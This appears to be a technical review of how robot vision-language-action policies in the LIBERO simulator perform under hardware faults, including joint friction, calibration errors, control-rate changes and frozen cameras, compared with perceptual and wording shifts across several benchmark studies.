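In MuJoCo, the physics engine LIBERO uses, friction loss corresponds to the Coulomb term F<sub>c</sub> in the simple friction model. Jo and colleagues leave the viscous term unchanged. They state the multiplier for friction loss but not the nominal value it multiplies. robosuite's *Robot Model*, part of the documentation for the software that simulates LIBERO's arm, describes friction loss as a setting for each joint but gives no default.

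It is still possible to calculate how large the nominal value would have to be to stop a joint completely. The joint can't start moving under its own motor if

scale × nominal friction loss > motor torque limit

As an illustration, a wrist motor might be limited to 12 N·m and a shoulder motor to 80 N·m. At a scale of 150, the wrist can't turn if its nominal friction loss is above 0.08 N·m. Even at a scale of 300, the shoulder can turn unless its nominal friction loss is above about 0.27 N·m. If both joints had a nominal friction loss of 0.1 N·m, the wrist would freeze at all three scales, while the shoulder could still move at each of them.

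The success rates are consistent with this. For the forearm, wrist and hand joints, π0.5 scored almost the same at 150, 200 and 300 times the normal friction, and always within about 2 points of its score with the same joint locked. If friction had only slowed these joints, doubling it should have made a difference. The elbow's score fell from 9.6 to 5.9 percent as friction increased, close to the 5.1 percent for a locked elbow. For these four joints, the friction test may largely have repeated the locked-joint test.

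π0.5 never succeeded with a locked shoulder, but with friction in that joint it succeeded in 64.3 percent of episodes at the lowest scale and 34.0 percent at the highest, so the shoulder must have moved in at least some episodes. This is the best support in the table for treating friction as a separate kind of fault. The difference is smaller for the base and upper-arm joints, where success rates at the highest friction scale are only 3 and 6.5 percentage points above those with the joint locked.

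A joint can also stay still even when its motor is strong enough to turn it, as in the earlier example of repeated 5 mm commands. *robosuite* (2020), which introduced the software of that name, describes a hand-pose controller that computes the torques needed to move the hand from its current pose to the desired one. A small command may therefore produce too little torque to overcome the friction. A controller that applies more torque may be able to do the task, but the policy's commands to this one still have no effect.

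The best way to tell whether a task is still feasible with a fault is therefore to find a controller that completes it. Jo and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. When the upper-arm joint had 300 times its normal friction, their correction module raised π0.5's success rate from 44.0 to 55.6 percent, so the base policy was failing some tasks that the arm could complete.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *RoboAda*. They doubled the friction in all seven joints, using a friction model that includes the extra torque a joint needs to start moving. The success rate of Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future camera images along with its actions, fell from 97.5 percent on the healthy arm to 28.3 percent. When a correction method adjusted the policy's commands, its success rate under the same fault was 73.3 percent. Most of the episodes were therefore feasible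 despite the fault, but the uncorrected policy failed many of them.

In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, one joint had only 80 percent of its normal torque. Cosmos Policy planned a suitable route but timed out after 520 steps, while the arm completed the task in 217 steps with the corrected commands. LIBERO counts both a time-out and a dropped bowl as failures, so the success rate does not distinguish an arm that needs stronger commands from one that can't do the task. Stronger commands can only help up to a point, however. *Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities* (2024), a simulation study of a degrading Panda arm, caps each joint's torque at the rated maximum, which restricts the arm's response once the joints have degraded badly.

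The friction multipliers in these two studies are not comparable. Doubling friction in all joints hurt Cosmos Policy's performance more than a 150-fold increase in one joint hurt π0.5's, on average. Part of the difference comes from the number of joints affected and the choice of model, and part probably comes from much higher starting friction in the Cosmos Policy study.

Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) simulate wear in more detail in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*. Their benchmark, RoboStress, represents a worn joint by increasing its friction, backlash and compliance (bending under load). They ran 20 episodes of each LIBERO task. π0.5 succeeded in 97.0 percent of episodes on the healthy arm, 55.6 percent with a worn elbow, and 43.9 percent with wear in the three joints nearest the base.

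The elbow result is far better than the 6 to 10 percent that Jo and colleagues found when they increased friction in that joint alone. A worn elbow that still moves is evidently much less harmful than one that is nearly stuck. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, scored 91.1 percent on the healthy arm but 36.8 percent when Lee and colleagues increased only friction, so friction can seriously reduce performance without the other effects of wear.

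One of Lee and colleagues' tests steadily increases friction during each episode to represent a change in temperature, and π0.5 scores 54.1 percent on it. The change is unrealistically fast, since even the 520-step episode described above lasts only 26 seconds at LIBERO's 20 steps per second. A real gearbox takes an hour or more to warm up, and its friction usually falls as it warms. The test is better evidence of whether a policy can cope with a changing joint than of how it would perform in the cold.

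### What happens when the fault goes away

A fault could harm a policy only while it lasts, or it could leave the robot in a situation from which the policy can't recover. To distinguish these possibilities, Jo and colleagues locked a joint for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue from wherever the arm had ended up. The longer the lock had lasted, the less often the policy completed the task.

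After the lock is released, the action-to-motion map f is back to normal, so the remaining failures must come from what happened during the lock. Jo and colleagues conclude that the fault pushes the robot into states far from those in the training data, where the policy no longer chooses good actions. They therefore argue that a correction must act during the fault.

The large drop that Fei and colleagues found when a healthy arm started in unusual poses supports this reading.

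Two other causes are possible, and neither would reflect a failure to handle unfamiliar arm poses. The arm may have tipped over the bowl or pushed it out of reach, so that no policy could finish the task. The policy may also have run out of time. If it loses 200 of its 520 steps to the lock, it has only 320 left, unless the time limit restarts at release, which the paper does not state.

Three further tests could separate these effects. The first would return the objects to their starting positions but leave the arm in its pose at release. The second would return the arm to its starting pose but leave the objects where they were at release. The third would hold a healthy arm still for the same number of steps, to measure the effect of the delay alone. Without these tests, the experiment shows that a temporary fault can do lasting harm, but not how much of that harm comes from the policy.

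### Why the base joint did so much better in another study

Arslan and Erkent (2026), in *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control*, found a very different result for the base joint. They tested VLA-Adapter, a VLA model built around a half-billion-parameter language model, on LIBERO-Spatial. They gave each fault a weakness w between 0 (healthy) and 1 (locked), and multiplied both the joint's range and its actuator gain by 1 − w. The actuator gain sets how much torque a given control signal produces.

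The unmodified model succeeded in 97.5 percent of episodes on the healthy arm. Its success rates with one weakened joint were:

| Joint | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Shoulder | 45.0 | 15.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper arm | 95.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 72.5 |
| Elbow | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forearm | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Wrist | 100 | 95.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
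| Hand | 100 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 72.5 |

As in Jo and colleagues' tests, faults in the shoulder and elbow did the most harm, and faults in the forearm did little. But weakening the base joint did almost no harm here, whereas locking it lowered π0.5's score by 39 points.

The small number of episodes does not explain this. Arslan and Erkent ran only four episodes per task, or 40 for each score in the table. If the episodes are independent, 40 successes out of 40 would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 91 percent. The intermediate scores are much less certain. The shoulder's 45 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 31 to 60 percent.

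Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies define the fault. At a weakness of 0.9, the base joint keeps a tenth of its range, about 33 degrees, which is twice what Jo and colleagues allowed in their mildest range test. This lets a hand 60 cm from the joint sweep through about 34 cm. It is therefore fairest to compare VLA-Adapter's 100 percent with π0.5's 85.5 percent at 5 percent of the range, rather than with its 57.4 percent when the base is locked.

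The choice of tasks could explain the rest of the difference. Arslan and Erkent used only LIBERO-Spatial, while Jo and colleagues averaged results over four suites. If π0.5 scored 100 percent on LIBERO-Spatial with the 5 percent range and about 81 percent on the other three suites, its average would be 85.5 percent. Separate scores for each suite would show whether this happened.

Gravity may explain why the lower actuator gain caused no problems at the base joint, whose motor doesn't have to hold the arm up. The shoulder and elbow motors do, so the arm sags if they deliver less torque than the controller commands. At a weakness of 0.3, the shoulder still has about 141 degrees of range, which should be enough for most movements over a table, so the weaker motor is a more likely cause of the fall to 45 percent than the narrower range.

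The elbow is harder to interpret because Arslan and Erkent do not specify where the reduced range lies. The Panda's elbow normally moves between −176 and −4 degrees. Halving that range around its midpoint leaves −133 to −47 degrees, while halving both limits leaves −88 to −2 degrees. An elbow that starts at −130 degrees is inside the first range but far outside the second. A weakness of 0.5 could therefore restrict the elbow moderately or make its starting pose impossible.

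The remaining range can't be the only factor, because π0.5 scored 91.7 percent with a twentieth of the wrist's range, while VLA-Adapter scored 67.5 percent with a tenth. The weaker motor, the position of the remaining range and the choice of model could each explain the difference. Because the fault changes motor gain and range together, these results can't show which is responsible.

A task can be possible even when a policy scores 0 on it. With the elbow at a weakness of 0.5, the unmodified VLA-Adapter failed all 40 episodes, but a version that Arslan and Erkent retrained to take the joints' condition into account succeeded in 34 percent of its episodes. With the shoulder or elbow at a weakness of 0.9, both versions failed every episode. Arslan and Erkent attribute this to physical limits, which is plausible, but the results don't rule out that another policy could succeed.

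## What happens when calibration, motor strength, timing or the gripper changes?

Many hardware changes leave every joint working. The arm may move slightly to one side of the commanded direction, move a little too far, or run its control loop at the wrong rate. Cui and colleagues designed LIBERO-RIG to measure how such changes affect success. Each test changes one of eleven properties of the robot's set-up, at one of five levels of severity, and keeps the LIBERO task, instruction and objects the same. They ran 881,500 episodes across nine models, with 500 episodes for each combination of task suite, property and level. LingBot-VA was run only on LIBERO-10, so the averages below cover the other eight models.

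Those eight models succeeded in 93.2 percent of episodes on the unaltered set-up, 76.7 percent at level 3 and 50.9 percent at level 5. These averages include four camera changes. The table gives average success rates for the other seven changes, in percent.

| Change | Level 1 to level 5 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated command frame | 2 to 25 degrees | 75 | 28 |
| Commands too strong or too weak | 5 to 50 percent | 91 | 74 |
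| Control rate (normally 20 Hz) | 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 Hz | 79 | 59 |
| Noise in the reported hand pose | 2 mm and 0.5 degrees to 50 mm and 8 degrees | 93 | 90 |
| Robot base moved and turned | 1 cm and 2 degrees to 15 cm and 25 degrees | 69 | 33 |
| Table raised or lowered | 1 to 10 cm | 85 | 48 |
| Gripper pads larger or smaller | 5 to 25 percent | 85 | 73 |

The levels for control rate are not in order of severity, since the worst result, 15 percent, came at 5 Hz, which is level 4. Cui and colleagues chose the levels separately for each change and do not claim that the levels match the drift of real robots, so the table can't show which fault matters most in practice. All the tests use one simulated arm with one fault at a time. A robot with both a calibration error and weak motors might do worse than either result suggests.

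### A rotated command frame

A robot that uses a camera to guide its arm needs to know how the camera's directions correspond to the arm's. If someone knocks the camera or remounts the arm, this calibration can be wrong by several degrees. LIBERO-RIG represents this error by applying a fixed rotation to the hand's movement and turning, but not to the gripper command.

Four of the models had these success rates on LIBERO-Spatial, in percent:

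| Model | Action type | Healthy | 2° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 25° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Absolute | 97.6 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 94.6 |
| π0.5 | Delta | 98.4 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 94.2 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Delta | 97.0 | 96.8 | 95.0 | 84.0 | 57.4 | 24.2 |
| NORA | Delta | 89.0 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 20.4 | 3.6 |

Over all suites and levels, X-VLA averaged 96.8 percent, compared with 97.6 percent on the healthy arm. Every other model lost far more.

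A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the hand has to move 20 cm to a goal and the frame is off by 10 degrees. If the hand makes the whole movement without correction, it ends up 2 × 20 × sin(5°), or 3.5 cm, from the goal. If the controller aims at the same goal again, the fault rotates this 3.5 cm movement by 10 degrees too. Each attempt multiplies the remaining error by 2 × sin(5°), or 0.174, so the second attempt leaves an error of about 6 mm and the third about 1 mm.

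This case is idealised because it assumes that the hand completes each movement before the controller aims again. In LIBERO, the hand covers only about 17 percent of a commanded movement before the next command arrives. If that fraction also applies to absolute targets, each step leaves 83.0 percent of the distance to a fixed goal on a healthy arm, 83.3 percent with the frame rotated by 10 degrees, and 84.9 percent with it rotated by 25 degrees. Bringing the hand from 20 cm to within 5 mm of the goal would then take 20 steps on the healthy arm and only three more at 25 degrees, although the rotation would also curve the hand's path.

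Delta actions give the controller no fixed goal, so nothing brings the hand back towards the intended path until the network receives a new image. Even then, the network has to output a good action for a hand position that may not have been in its training data. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review of robot learning, makes a similar argument about lag and slip.

X-VLA receives new images least often of the models that execute whole chunks. It executes 30 actions, which takes 1.5 seconds, before its network runs again, yet it copes best with the rotated frame. This supports the idea that the controller makes the correction, not the network.

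However, the result depends on how the benchmark applies the fault. For X-VLA, Cui and colleagues rotate the displacement from the hand to its goal, which leaves the goal in the right place. A different calibration error could rotate the goals about the robot's base. With a 10-degree rotation, a goal 60 cm from the base would be about 10 cm from the object, and the controller would move the hand to that wrong position. X-VLA's scores therefore don't show that absolute actions protect against every calibration error.

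Cui and colleagues call the link between action type and sensitivity an association, because X-VLA also differs from the other models in training data and chunk length. Chunk length alone does not explain the differences among the delta models. Cosmos Policy executes 16 actions per chunk and π0.5 executes five, but Cosmos Policy did slightly better with a 10-degree rotation, averaging 89 percent over the four suites compared with 84 percent for π0.5.

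### What happens when only the action type changes

A fairer comparison is to train the same model with each type of action. Zuo, An and colleagues (2026) did this in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models*, using a policy that predicts a future camera image along with its actions. The policy succeeded in 98.4 percent of LIBERO episodes with delta actions and 94.4 percent with absolute actions. The gap was much wider on LIBERO-Plus, where the policy succeeded in 85.8 percent of episodes with delta actions and 61.1 percent with absolute actions. Among the kinds of change the researchers single out, absolute actions did better only when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose.

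Part of the gap came from how the network represented rotation. When Zuo and colleagues described the hand's orientation with six numbers instead of three, the absolute version's score rose to 98.0 percent on LIBERO and 71.7 percent on LIBERO-Plus. Comparisons between action types can therefore partly reflect how rotation is represented.

Delta actions also did better in real-robot trials by Feng and colleagues. On a single arm, a policy that generates hand poses by flow matching had an average progress score of 91.4 with delta actions and 74.0 with absolute ones. They attribute this to small relative movements being easier for a network to learn than positions spread across the whole workspace, but they expect delta actions to be more sensitive to delay and noisy feedback.

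Neither study rotated the command frame, so the proposed explanation for X-VLA's result still lacks a direct test. Together, the studies suggest that absolute actions may let the controller correct some faults in execution but can make the network's task harder.

*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed to make delta actions less dependent on a fixed frame. The model predicts a local frame from the current observation, then composes the movement in that frame. With unfamiliar starting poses on LIBERO-Plus, it succeeded in 66.0 percent of episodes, compared with 37.2 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. But the model converts its actions back to the world frame before the robot executes them, so an error in the arm's frame would rotate them like any other actions. The method therefore offers no obvious protection against this fault.

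### Commands that are too strong or too weak

Scaling every command by a fixed factor reduced success much less than rotating it did. With a 20 percent scaling error (level 3), the models still averaged 91 percent success.

This probably depends more on the direction of the error than on its size. A 20 percent error leaves an uncorrected 20 cm movement 4 cm too short or too long, which is slightly more than the 3.5 cm error from a 10-degree rotation. A hand that stops short is still on the way to the object, and another command in the same direction finishes the movement. But a rotated command puts the hand to one side, where it may touch another object or close on the edge of the bowl.

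At level 5, where commands are 50 percent too strong or too weak, the average fell to 74 percent. Cosmos Policy dropped to 61.8 percent and MolmoAct to 55.0 percent, though both coped with small errors. Cui and colleagues suggest that large errors disrupt the precise movements around a grasp.

The simulator also caps each command at its normal maximum. This softens the effect of overstrong motors on fast movements, because a command at 80 percent of the maximum can grow by only a quarter instead of a half. When the motors are weak, the cap limits how much the policy can compensate, because it can't double a command that is already at the maximum. A combined score for overstrong and weak motors doesn't show this difference.

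*RobustVLA* (2025), another robustness test for VLA models, represents actuator wear and calibration drift by adding the same offset to every action instead of multiplying it. When the policy commands no movement, multiplying the command leaves the arm still, but adding an offset of 1 mm per command makes the hand drift. If the arm covers 17 percent of each command before the next one arrives, the drift at 20 commands a second is about 3.4 mm per second.

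*RobustVLA* also uses this offset to represent a joint whose zero point is wrong. That makes sense for absolute joint targets, where a wrong zero point shifts every target by a constant amount. With delta actions, most of the error cancels, as it does for a slipped encoder, so a constant drift would represent a wrong zero point poorly.

### A moved base or a different table height

Moving the robot's base changes where the arm starts. At level 3, the base moves 5 cm and turns 10 degrees while the objects stay in place. If the hand is 50 cm from the base, the turn alone shifts it by nearly 9 cm. The models averaged 69 percent, but OpenVLA-OFT scored 39 percent on LIBERO-Goal. The cameras record the change, so this test combines an unfamiliar body position with unfamiliar images.

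X-VLA again did best, averaging 85.9 percent across all levels. This agrees with Zuo and colleagues' finding that absolute actions helped with unfamiliar starting poses. If the network gives the object's position in the room, the hand can reach it from many starting points.

Changing the table's height had the opposite effect. The objects move up or down with the table, so heights learned in training are no longer correct. On LIBERO-Spatial, a 4 cm change reduced X-VLA's success rate to 69.2 percent, and a 10 cm change reduced it to 3.4 percent. π0.5, which uses delta actions, still scored 97.4 and 88.2 percent. X-VLA may have learned to send the hand to particular heights instead of working out the table's height from the image. If so, a controller that accurately reaches absolute targets is a disadvantage, because it moves the hand to the wrong height.

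### Errors in the arm's reported position

A robot can also move correctly but report the wrong position to its policy. Cui and colleagues added random noise to the reported hand pose while the controller kept using the true joint angles. At level 3, with 10 mm of noise, the average was 93.1 percent, almost the same as on the healthy set-up.

NORA, MolmoAct and LingBot-VA never receive the arm's state, and most of the other models make little use of it. Before the arm moves, the camera images are the same with or without noise in the reported state, so any change in the first action must come from that noise. At the highest noise level, 50 mm, OpenVLA-OFT's first action changed by about 7 percent of the size of a typical action. π0.5's first action changed no more than it normally varies at random.

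X-VLA relies on the report, and its first action changed about 20 times as much as OpenVLA-OFT's. Even so, its success rate stayed above 80 percent until the noise reached 50 mm.

Cui and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA-OFT needed the arm's reported position by freezing that reading or replacing it with random values. The model still succeeded in about 97 percent of LIBERO-Spatial episodes, which suggests that it finds the arm in the camera images.

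Noise inside the controller harms OpenVLA-OFT much more, as the earlier scores at 20 mm show. On LIBERO-Spatial, the harm begins at about 10 mm, as shown in the full results (in percent).

| Position noise | Only in the report to the policy | Inside the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| 5 mm | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| 10 mm | 97.2 | 89.0 |
| 20 mm | 96.0 | 47.0 |

These results come from one model on one suite, and they do not mean that policies can generally ignore false position reports.

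A policy can come to rely heavily on proprioceptive readings, such as the height of the robot's hand. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained π0 on a real robot to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in all 30 trials at that height, but in none of the 30 trials at each of two other heights, 72 and 90 cm. When the researchers shifted the reported hand height to match the new table, it succeeded in all 30 trials at each height. The policy had learned to link its actions to the hand's height, although the actions were relative movements.

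The robot had no fault in this experiment, and its position reports were accurate. But, at least in the wrist camera's view, lowering the table by 8 cm gives the network much the same input as keeping the table at its normal height with a hand-height reading that is 8 cm too low. The result suggests that a constant encoder or calibration error could also make this policy fail.

Differences in training data may explain why π0 did so much better in LIBERO-RIG, where it scored 84.8 percent on LIBERO-Spatial with a 10 cm change in table height. Zhao and colleagues recorded every demonstration at one table height, so hand height reliably predicted the next action. Training on LIBERO's varied scenes may make hand height a less useful predictor. The type of error also differs. LIBERO-RIG draws new noise at every step, while a slipped encoder gives a steady offset that a network could wrongly treat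 as a real change in pose.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the policy's dependence on the reported height by adding up to 5 cm of random noise to it during training. The policy then succeeded in 24 of 30 trials at 72 cm and 11 of 30 at 90 cm. Without the state input, it succeeded in all 30 trials at 72 cm and 17 of 30 at 90 cm, and wide-angle wrist cameras raised the successes at 90 cm to 29. An incorrect state reading can't affect a policy that has no state input, but the policy needs cameras that show enough of the task.

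### A controller running at the wrong rate

A policy trained at 20 commands a second may run on a robot whose controller is slower or faster. Cui and colleagues tested rates from 5 to 100 Hz and kept the time limit constant in seconds, so an 11-second episode contained 220 commands at 20 Hz but only 55 at 5 Hz. They had predicted in writing that these changes would do little harm, but at 5 Hz the models' average success rate fell to 15 percent.

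The main problem is overshoot. At 20 Hz, the arm has only 50 milliseconds to follow each command before the next replaces it, and it covers about 17 percent of the requested distance. Policies trained on such an arm learn to issue commands near the 5 cm maximum, even when the intended movement is much smaller. At 5 Hz, each command lasts 200 milliseconds and the arm covers about 64 percent of the distance, so a 5 cm command moves it 3.2 cm instead of 0.85 cm.

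The eight actions in one OpenVLA-OFT chunk moved the hand 4.8 cm when replayed at 20 Hz and 17.4 cm when replayed at 5 Hz. The percentages and distances come from this one chunk, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure the average effect.

At 5 Hz, the arm moves at about the same overall speed, because commands arrive a quarter as often but each moves it nearly four times as far. But the policy also goes four times as long without a new image. For OpenVLA-OFT, the gap between images grows from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds.

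Cui and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the effect of having too few commands from the effect of waiting longer for images. In the first, they gave the policy the same number of commands as at 20 Hz, which lengthens the episode at low rates and shortens it at high ones. In the second, they kept the time limit but ran the network every 0.4 seconds for OpenVLA-OFT and every 0.25 seconds for π0.5, as far as the chunk length allowed. The table gives success as a percentage of each model's score on the healthy set-up, with ten episodes per task.

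| Model and rate | Standard test | Same number of commands | Same interval between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, 5 Hz | 9.9 | 20.6 | 80.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 10 Hz | 73.6 | 79.5 | 93.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 100 Hz | 70.7 | 3.4 | 70.7 |
| π0.5, 5 Hz | 50.0 | 80.4 | 89.0 |
| π0.5, 10 Hz | 93.6 | 98.2 | 94.9 |
| π0.5, 100 Hz | 92.9 | 3.6 | 49.0 |

At 5 Hz, quadrupling the time recovered about 12 percent of OpenVLA-OFT's loss and about 61 percent of π0.5's. More frequent images recovered about 78 percent for both models. The effects of extra time and more frequent images overlap, so their percentages can't be added. π0.5 probably lost less in the standard test because it normally executes only five actions before running its network again.

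Frequent updates also explain π0.5's high score at 100 Hz. In the standard test, it received a new image every 50 milliseconds. When Cui and colleagues made it execute full ten-action chunks, its relative score fell from 92.9 to 49.0 percent. The scores at 100 Hz with the same number of commands were very low because 220 commands lasted only 2.2 seconds, which was too little time for the task.

Using absolute actions did not protect X-VLA at 5 Hz. It failed every episode in three suites and succeeded in 22.4 percent of episodes on LIBERO-Goal. Overshoot is a less likely cause for this model, because each action specifies a fixed target where the arm should stop. But the targets are spaced for 20 Hz, so the planned path takes four times as long at 5 Hz. Any path that needs more than 55 targets can't finish within an 11-second episode.

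Cosmos Policy did badly at both lower and higher rates, averaging 40 percent at 10 Hz and 56 percent at 50 Hz. Cui and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict video at a fixed frame rate may learn actions that depend on that rate. LingBot-VA, which also predicts video, had similar trouble, but two models are too few to establish the cause.

A delay between a command and its execution can be even more harmful. In a pilot test, a delay of 400 milliseconds reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97 to 1 percent. Cui and colleagues left delays out of the final benchmark because software around the policy can compensate by waiting for the arm to settle before requesting a new chunk of actions. That works in LIBERO because the objects don't move by themselves. On a conveyor belt, or next to a person, the scene could change while the arm waits.

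### Larger and smaller gripper pads

The last test makes the two rubber pads on the gripper up to 25 percent smaller or larger. At the largest change, the models averaged 73 percent across both directions. Cui and colleagues also replayed recorded human demonstrations on the altered gripper, and reported the two directions separately. The replays succeeded at 89 to 100 percent of their usual rate with smaller, worn pads, but at 37 to 72 percent of it with the largest pads.

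Even the largest pads reduce the gripper's 79 mm opening by only 2 mm, so it still fits around objects, but larger pads can make a grasp less stable. One LIBERO-10 task requires the arm to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. With the largest pads, no model succeeded in more than two of 22 episodes. In the episodes that Cui and colleagues examined, the gripper picked up the mug but dropped it on the way.

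A replay can't adjust its grasp, so these results do not show how well a policy could adapt to either kind of pad. If worn pads did not lower the models' success rate, and each kind was used in half the episodes, an average of 73 percent would imply a success rate of about 54 percent with the largest pads. Checking this would require the models' scores for each kind of pad.

The replays also cover only one effect of wear. The simulated pads shrink but keep the same friction, so the good results do not show that a gripper with smooth or greasy pads would work as well.

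## Are body faults harder on a policy than perceptual and semantic shifts?

Experiments so far do not show that either kind of change is harder on policies in general. In one benchmark, the most harmful change is a moved camera at one severity level, a slow control rate at the next and a rotated command frame at the highest. The order also differs between models. There is less evidence on whether robustness to other changes carries over to changes in the body, but it is more consistent. Policies trained to cope with altered images or noisy actions have done no better when the body changed.

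### What the perceptual and semantic benchmarks find

LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks, in seven categories. When Fei and colleagues introduced it in 2025, moving the scene camera reduced π0's success rate from 94.2 percent to about 14 percent. Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) compares earlier models with a new one, also called ΔWAM. The new model learns to predict future video along with its actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

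| Category | What changes | OpenVLA-OFT (2025 test) | π0.5 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Position, angle or distance of the scene camera | 56.4 | 75.4 | 60.9 |
| Robot initial state | The arm's starting joint angles | 31.9 | 77.5 | 96.2 |
| Language | The wording of the instruction | 79.5 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 88.7 | 96.9 | 86.8 |
| Background | Textures of the room and table | 93.3 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
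| Noise | Blur and other image distortions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 96.4 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 74.2 | 85.7 | 58.4 |
| Reported total | | 69.6 | 85.7 | 87.8 |

*RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a LIBERO-Plus total counts every variant equally, so categories with more variants have more weight. ΔWAM has a higher total than π0.5, but a lower plain average across the seven categories (83.4 percent against 86.5 percent). Unequal category sizes don't seem to explain this reversal. ΔWAM's total is 4.4 points above its plain average, while the difference is never more than 0.1 points for the other 14 models in the comparison. ΔWAM's lead over π0.5 is therefore uncertain, and the category scores are more informative than the total.

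Even the category scores depend heavily on the set-up. Two runs of π0 in the same comparison scored 13.8 and 61.0 percent in the camera category. Layout was ΔWAM's worst category in LIBERO-Plus, but on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a benchmark for two-armed robots with the same seven categories, ΔWAM scored 91.3 percent on layout and only 19.1 percent on camera changes.

Fei and colleagues' more detailed tests suggest why changes to cameras and layouts reduce success so much. In their first round of tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7 percent of episodes with a changed scene camera, but a version without a wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8 percent. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so moving the scene camera doesn't change its view. In the layout category, several models did well with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target object moved. Fei and colleagues conclude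 that the models had partly memorised where the target would be.

The "robot initial state" category doesn't involve a fault, and high scores there don't guarantee good performance with a damaged arm. π0.5 scored 46 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT in this category, but only 6 points higher in Jo and colleagues' tests with a locked joint. That contrast may be partly due to differences between the checkpoints, and partly to the lock lasting the whole episode.

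### Why a small loss under rewording can mislead

Rewording the instruction did less harm than most of the other changes in the original LIBERO-Plus tests. This could mean that the models interpreted the new wording correctly, or that any wording had little effect on their actions.

Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate stayed almost the same on LIBERO-Object and fell substantially only on LIBERO-Long. They then kept the scene but changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce. Success fell to nearly zero, and the robot often carried out the original task.

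The model could therefore score well on reworded instructions by recognising the scene and repeating the task it had learned there. Rewording keeps the goal the same, so the test can't reveal this. π0.5 and ΔWAM have higher language scores than OpenVLA-OFT, but those scores also come from reworded instructions, so they don't show whether the newer models would follow a changed goal.

LIBERO-PRO, another 2025 benchmark, does change the goal. According to Cui and colleagues, it also varies the objects' positions and appearance, the instruction and the visual surroundings, but not the robot's hardware. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus as sharp drops in performance under minor changes, which suggest that the models memorise their training data.

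Wang and colleagues' own benchmark has five levels, each adding to the changes in the level before. Level 1 moves the objects slightly, and level 2 moves them further. Level 3 rearranges the scene, for example by swapping the target with another object. Level 4 changes colours, textures and sizes and adds unfamiliar objects, and level 5 rewords the instruction. Wang and colleagues also collected 2,520 human demonstrations covering 600 tasks in 100 scenes, so that each scene has several tasks and a model can't infer the task from the scene alone. The models they trained still did notably worse at higher levels.

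The same caution applies to sensor readings. NORA shows that a policy can be immune to errors in an input if it never uses that input, though it then loses any information the input carried. A policy can't avoid using its body, because the body carries out every action. This is a reason to expect body faults to be harder to overcome through training, but it doesn't show that they reduce success more.

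### When a camera fails

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T, a VLA model from NVIDIA, with either the scene camera or the wrist camera broken. This hardware failure reaches the policy as a perceptual shift. A blackout replaced the image with a black frame, while a freeze kept repeating the last frame from before the fault. Each success rate in the table comes from 450 episodes on LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal, with the fault present from the start.

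| Fault | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 28.9 | 51.6 |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8 to 9.3 across the two models | |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0 to 3.6 across the two models | |

A frozen camera image did more harm than a black one. A black frame differs from anything in normal operation, but a frozen frame looks like an ordinary view of the table, and a policy without memory cannot detect that it is out of date. For the first 20 steps after the wrist camera froze, the commands pointed in almost the same direction as those on a healthy robot. By steps 50 to 79, they were almost unrelated to the healthy robot's commands.

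A frozen camera can mislead a policy much as the locked elbow did in the earlier example, because the image stays the same and the policy may repeat its command. With a frozen camera, though, the arm does move, and it can keep going until it hits something or reaches a joint limit.

Suh and colleagues' measurements of physical harm on LIBERO-Spatial fit this explanation. π0.5 moved an object other than the target by more than 2 cm in 5.3 percent of episodes when the wrist camera was black from the start, and in 42.7 percent when it was frozen. Contact forces above 100 N lasted for at least five steps in 36.0 percent of episodes with the frozen camera, and in none with the black one. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 3.3 percent of episodes with a black wrist camera and in 82.0 percent with a frozen one.

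The timing of the freeze also affected the results. When the wrist camera froze after the gripper had closed, π0.5 succeeded in 69.3 percent of episodes, compared with none when the camera froze at the start. When the scene camera froze after the gripper had closed, π0.5 succeeded in only 6.7 percent, probably because it still needed that camera to find the plate.

Proprioception helped much more with black images than with frozen ones, even though it could in principle reveal that the arm was moving while the image stayed the same. A version of π0.5 trained without it did 10.6 points worse with a black scene camera, but only 1.4 points worse with a frozen one. Suh and colleagues also report that the released LIBERO version of π0.5 doesn't use proprioception, although Cui and colleagues list it among that model's inputs. If Suh and colleagues are right, the missing input would explain why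 noise in the reported hand pose had no effect on π0.5 in LIBERO-RIG.

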